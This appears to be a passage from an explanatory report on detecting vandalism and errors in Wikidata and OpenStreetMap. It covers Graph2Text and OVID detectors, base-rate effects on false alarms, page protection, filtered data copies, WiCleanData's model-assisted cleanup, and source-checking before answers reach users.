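If software reverted every edit it flagged, it would undo more than five honest edits for each piece of vandalism. A person who spent half a minute on each flagged edit could check all 1,178 in about ten hours, while checking all 100,000 edits at that pace would take more than 800 hours.

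Graph2Text's real false-alarm rate is higher than in this example. Editors had reverted 6.2% of the edits in its test data, and it had to flag 9% of all edits to catch 90% of those. Out of 1,000 edits, that means about 56 correct flags and 34 false ones, so it flagged roughly 3.6% of good edits. The test data had a much higher share of bad edits than the live site does, and the table shows how much that matters:

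| Share of edits that are vandalism | Flags that are right if f is 1% | Flags that are right if f is 3.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, roughly Wikidata's rollback rate | 15% | 5% |
| 1%, allowing for vandalism that rollback misses | 48% | 20% |
| 6.2%, as in the test data | 86% | 62% |

The first two rows use older counts that cover only edits made by people, and today's rate may differ. Still, most flags on the live site would probably be false alarms, while a developer who read only the test results could expect most to be right.

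### From a test score to a live service

Graph2Text went into production in November 2025, at the request of Wikimedia Enterprise. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, the first version of the live service left the name of the edited item out of the text and filled in missing details about people without accounts differently than the training data had. Although the model had not changed, its AUC on the sample that the expert had judged fell from 0.934 to 0.899, which wiped out most of its advantage over ORES. Trokhymovych found the faults by repeating the paper's test on the live service, and fixing them restored the score.

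Since July 15, 2026, anyone can follow the scores for Wikidata edits as a public stream, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. The extra load slowed the service for Wikimedia Enterprise, and engineers added capacity in August. The open Phabricator task *Move Wikidata tools to Lift Wing* tracks the volunteer tools that still need to switch from ORES.

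These scores don't block anything. A separate proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let the wikis' edit filters act on a similar score before an edit is saved. That would stop some vandalism before any reader or program could see it, but every false alarm would interrupt an honest editor. The proposal leaves out new pages because the model can't score them.

### OVID, a detector for OpenStreetMap

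Tempelmeier and Demidova (2021) built OVID, an older detector, for OpenStreetMap. It judges whole changesets using three kinds of information. The first is about the changeset, such as how many objects the mapper deleted, how large an area the edits cover and how long the comment is. The second is the mapper's history, including the age of the account and the number of weeks with any activity. The third describes each edit, for example whether it changed an object's name.

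A changeset can contain one malicious edit among many ordinary ones, and a plain average would hide it. OVID instead uses attention, the technique at the core of modern language models. It compares a summary of the mapper and the changeset, Q, with a description of each edit, K, and gives the edits weights of

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of each description and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then adds up the edits' features according to these weights. It does this several times in parallel, so that it can look for different patterns.

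To build training and test data, the researchers searched for repairs from 2014 to 2019 whose comments mentioned "vandalism" and traced them to the changesets they fixed. They added an equal number of ordinary changesets, for a total of 18,276. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of vandalism caught). OVID scored 81.7%, 4.7 points higher than the best older method.

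The score fell to 70.3% on a test set of about 1,000 cases of vandalism that OpenStreetMap's community had identified by hand and as many ordinary changesets. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, the full paper from 2022, attributes the drop to differences between the two sets of data. It also reports that OVID's precision on the main test fell from 80% to 67% without the mapper's history. A vandal with an old, active account would therefore be harder to catch. OVID is also weaker on changesets with very many edits, because it ignores the individual edits and uses only the totals and information about the mapper.

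Half of the test changesets were vandalism, so the base-rate problem is even greater here than with Graph2Text. OVID's results imply that it flagged about 20% of ordinary changesets. Nobody knows the real rate of vandalism in OpenStreetMap, but if it were 0.2%, fewer than one in 100 flagged changesets would be vandalism.

The paper suggests that a stricter setting could block changesets automatically. At that setting, OVID caught only 20% of the vandalism in the main test, and 97% of its flags were right. If 0.2% of changesets were vandalism, only about 6% of its flags would be right, and it would block about 15 honest changesets for each bad one. OpenStreetMap had no automatic vandalism detection of this kind when the paper came out. After the 2023 attacks, it capped the number of edits new accounts can make, whatever those edits contain.

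### Protecting pages and waiting for edits to settle

Protecting a page is simpler than scoring its edits. After the false report of Sam Altman's death, Wikipedia's administrators semi-protected his article, which blocks edits from the newest accounts. InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026) reports that people edited the article 22 times that day, compared with five times in the previous month. Kolbe and colleagues mention several temporary accounts that restored the claim after the first revert, and protection stops that kind of repetition.

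The page was protected only after Google had copied the false date. Protecting pages in advance would mean guessing which ones vandals will choose, which is hard because most vandalized Wikidata items had no earlier vandalism. Protection also slows honest updates, because a newcomer who knows that an executive has resigned has to ask someone else to make the change.

Companies that use the data can protect themselves by holding each new value for a day and then checking it against the source. Wikimedia Enterprise attaches a revert-risk score to each revision, which lets companies be more selective about which values they hold. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives an example with a 74% risk and says that customers can take the latest edit or wait for the next one, depending on their tolerance for risk.

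A rough calculation shows what the selective version could save. Suppose volunteers revert 90% of vandalism within a day, about the share that Carlini and colleagues' figures for Wikipedia suggest. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of vandalism and 3.6% of good edits, and that the vandalism it flags is no quicker to disappear than the rest:

| Policy | Vandalism that gets through | Average delay for a good edit |
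|---|---|---|
| Accept every edit at once | 100% | None |
| Hold every edit for a day | 10% | 24 hours |
| Hold only flagged edits for a day | 19% | About 50 minutes |

The selective policy lets through almost twice as much vandalism as holding every edit, but it delays good edits far less. Most good edits go through at once, and those that wait a full day come disproportionately from newcomers.

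Holding a new value until the entry's next revision, rather than for a fixed time, works badly for obscure entries. If nobody edits a minor footballer's item for three years, a correct value could be held that long. The next editor might also fix a spelling mistake and leave a false birth date untouched.

According to Wikimedia Enterprise's release notes, its feed has included revert-risk scores for articles since May 2024, along with maintenance tags and a marker for breaking news. For Wikidata, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata [1 week]* specifies that the score is optional. If the scoring service fails, Enterprise delivers the record without a score, so a missing score doesn't mean the risk is low. There seems to be no published measurement of how many bad entries the feed has kept out of customers' products.

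### Filtered copies of the map

Some companies clean a whole copy of OpenStreetMap before using it. Facebook began publishing one, called Daylight, in March 2020. Yunzhi (2021) explains in *Map Validation at Facebook* that software looked for spam, profanity and names from Pokémon, and that the company's mappers investigated each flag. They either removed the bad data from Facebook's copy or corrected it in OpenStreetMap.

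The team reported fixing more than 360 cases of vandalism and 16 profane names. It also repaired 4,100 broken relations and 122,000 objects with other faults, such as roads that crossed rivers without a bridge. Vandalism and profanity made up about 0.3% of the repairs. The post doesn't give the number of false alarms or of bad entries that got through.

Mappers objected that strange names can be real. One of them, GrizzlyTTU, recognized a Texas road called "Pikachu Pass" in the post's examples, pointed out that Pikachu is also a Brazilian surname, and drove out to ask the landowner. There was no road, only a strip where tractors had turned around, which a student had mapped during a training event. Facebook was right to suspect the name, but removing only the name left a false road on the map.

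A filtered copy can fall behind the original. A mapper noticed that Facebook seemed to have accidentally put a fake name back into OpenStreetMap, and suspected that the company had compared the map with outdated data. Mapbox's "Jewtropolis" error had a similar cause, because a Mapbox reviewer approved a name that volunteers had removed days earlier.

Overture Maps, which Meta founded with Amazon, Microsoft and TomTom, also publishes packaged releases that draw on OpenStreetMap. The release schedule limits how fresh the data in any such package can be. If a release came out every 30 days and took a week to check, its data would be between 7 and 37 days old, and the map would show a café that closed the day after the cutoff as open for more than a month.

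### Repairing Wikidata in bulk

Filtering single edits does not remove errors already in the data. WiCleanData, which Peng and colleagues presented in November 2026, tries to clean all of Wikidata at once, using the community's rules about what kinds of things a property can connect. It starts from the truthy export of May 9, 2026, and leaves out scholarly articles, items without English names and links to outside databases, which reduces the data to about 450 million facts.

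They first repaired the hierarchy of classes. For every link that makes class A a kind of class B, they asked three language models whether A is a kind of B and whether B is a kind of A:

| A is a kind of B | B is a kind of A | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Keeps the link |
| Yes | Yes | Merges the two classes |
| No | Yes | Removes the link, or merges the classes if removal would cut one off |
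| No | No | Removes the link, unless that would cut off too many classes |

By majority vote, the models rejected a link from "video work" to "video recording" because Wikidata defines "video recording" as a technique. Removing the link broke the chain that had made every film a kind of "condition".

Next, the researchers simplified the rules. Where a rule listed several closely related classes, their software looked for a broader class that covered them without letting in many other items. The rule for "notable work" had accepted humans and animal actors, and the new one accepts any individual animal, so it still allows the entry that lists *The Mask* as a notable work of Max the dog.

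In the last step, the software dropped every fact that still broke a rule. About 420 million facts, or 93%, remained.

WiCleanData, the cleaned version of Wikidata, has 35,000 classes, down from 4.2 million, and the average number of routes from a class to the top of the hierarchy fell from 75 to 5. Peng and colleagues tested both versions as background knowledge for other tasks. Accuracy in sorting items into categories was about the same (55.8% with Wikidata and 55.1% with WiCleanData) on items that both the task and the graph contained. With WiCleanData, scores for judging how similar two documents are rose from 0.197 to 0.230, but two of three measures of grouping similar items got worse.

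None of these tests checked whether the facts were true. The evaluation also doesn't show how many of the roughly 30 million dropped facts were correct. Some surely were, because a missing type is enough to exclude a fact. A false birthplace is kept as long as it is a place. The cleaned version also has no references or qualifiers, because the project starts from the truthy export, so a company can have two undated headquarters and still pass every rule.

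The language models also judged one link at a time. A book is reasonably a kind of communications medium, but further links in the cleaned hierarchy still make it a kind of "state".

### Checking statements against other sources

A program has to look outside the database to find out whether a statement is true. Adam and Kliegr built one that searches the web for a statement's subject, property and value, excludes Wikipedia, and takes the top five results. It splits each page into paragraphs and uses a language model to classify each one as directly proving the statement, giving some indication of it, or not supporting it. The program accepts only direct proof. The model is instructed to rely on the paragraph and not on what it learned in training.

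A test of the method used 1,719 true statements from biomedical papers and as many false ones. The method confirmed only 44% of the true statements, and 88% of the statements it confirmed were true. These results imply that it confirmed about 6% of the false ones.

The base rate now works in the method's favor, because most statements in a crowd source are true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false:

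| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 950 true statements | 418 | 532 |
| 50 false statements | 3 | 47 |

More than 99% of the confirmed statements are true, but so are about 92% of the unconfirmed ones. The method could therefore help suggest missing references, but a program that deleted every statement it couldn't confirm would remove far more true statements than false ones. Adam and Kliegr conclude that people need to oversee the method. Their test supplied passages from the right field, whereas a web search may find nothing relevant.

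A web page that supports a claim is weaker evidence if it copied the claim from Wikidata. In one example, the model confirms that Václav Havel received the Concordia Prize from a list of awards on an astrology site. The list is an odd mix of honors written in several styles, and it looks as if it could have come from Wikidata. Excluding Wikipedia from the search doesn't exclude the many sites that reuse Wikimedia's data.

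Wikimedia also uses a model to estimate how badly an article needs references. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) describes the system, which the Foundation first deployed to help outside users judge whether they can verify an article. The researchers evaluated it on the ten language editions with the most active users. It looks for claims that lack a source but doesn't check whether a cited source supports the claim. In Wiki Education's review of AI-written articles, citations that didn't support the claim were far more common than missing citations.

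### Checks before an answer reaches the user

A system that answers questions can keep the quality signals that simpler exports discard. For example, it could tell a model that Roku is in Los Gatos and include the year of the evidence and the name of the source. These data are available, and Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikidata API endpoints* promotes references, qualifiers and a public edit history as advantages of Wikidata. But it overstates the contrast between Wikidata and "other data sources that you need to fact-check yourself", since Havel's item alone had 53 statements without a required reference.

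Models often give little weight to the signals they receive, so a developer could put some of the judgment into fixed rules instead. For example, a program could accept a ten-year-old entry about where a river ends, but look for newer evidence if an entry about a company's headquarters was more than a year old. Li's audit suggests that this distinction would be useful, but nobody seems to have tested such age limits in a live product.

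Another proposal is to require a second source for facts that can do serious harm if wrong, such as a death, a criminal conviction or a permanent closure. tbreak observed that in Altman's case a single flagged edit was apparently enough to put a false date in the panel. A rule requiring a report from a major news outlet would have kept it out.

The second source has to be independent. Suppose a site wrongly lists a particular person as dead on one day in 10,000, and so does a second site. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 100 million days. If the second site copies half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong about once in 20,000 days, so the extra check only halves the risk.

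This rule would also delay true reports, especially of deaths covered only in a local newspaper. A program could reduce the delay by checking whether the source cited in the edit reports the death. Until it finds confirmation, it can leave the field blank, which is safer than repeating the claim or stating that the person is alive.

Finally, the answer can show the user how old its evidence is. Links to sources are already common, but Pew's browsing data suggest that few people open them. A sentence such as "Roku was based in Los Gatos as of 2016" puts the warning in the answer itself. The date has to be that of the evidence, not the last edit, which may only have fixed a spelling mistake.
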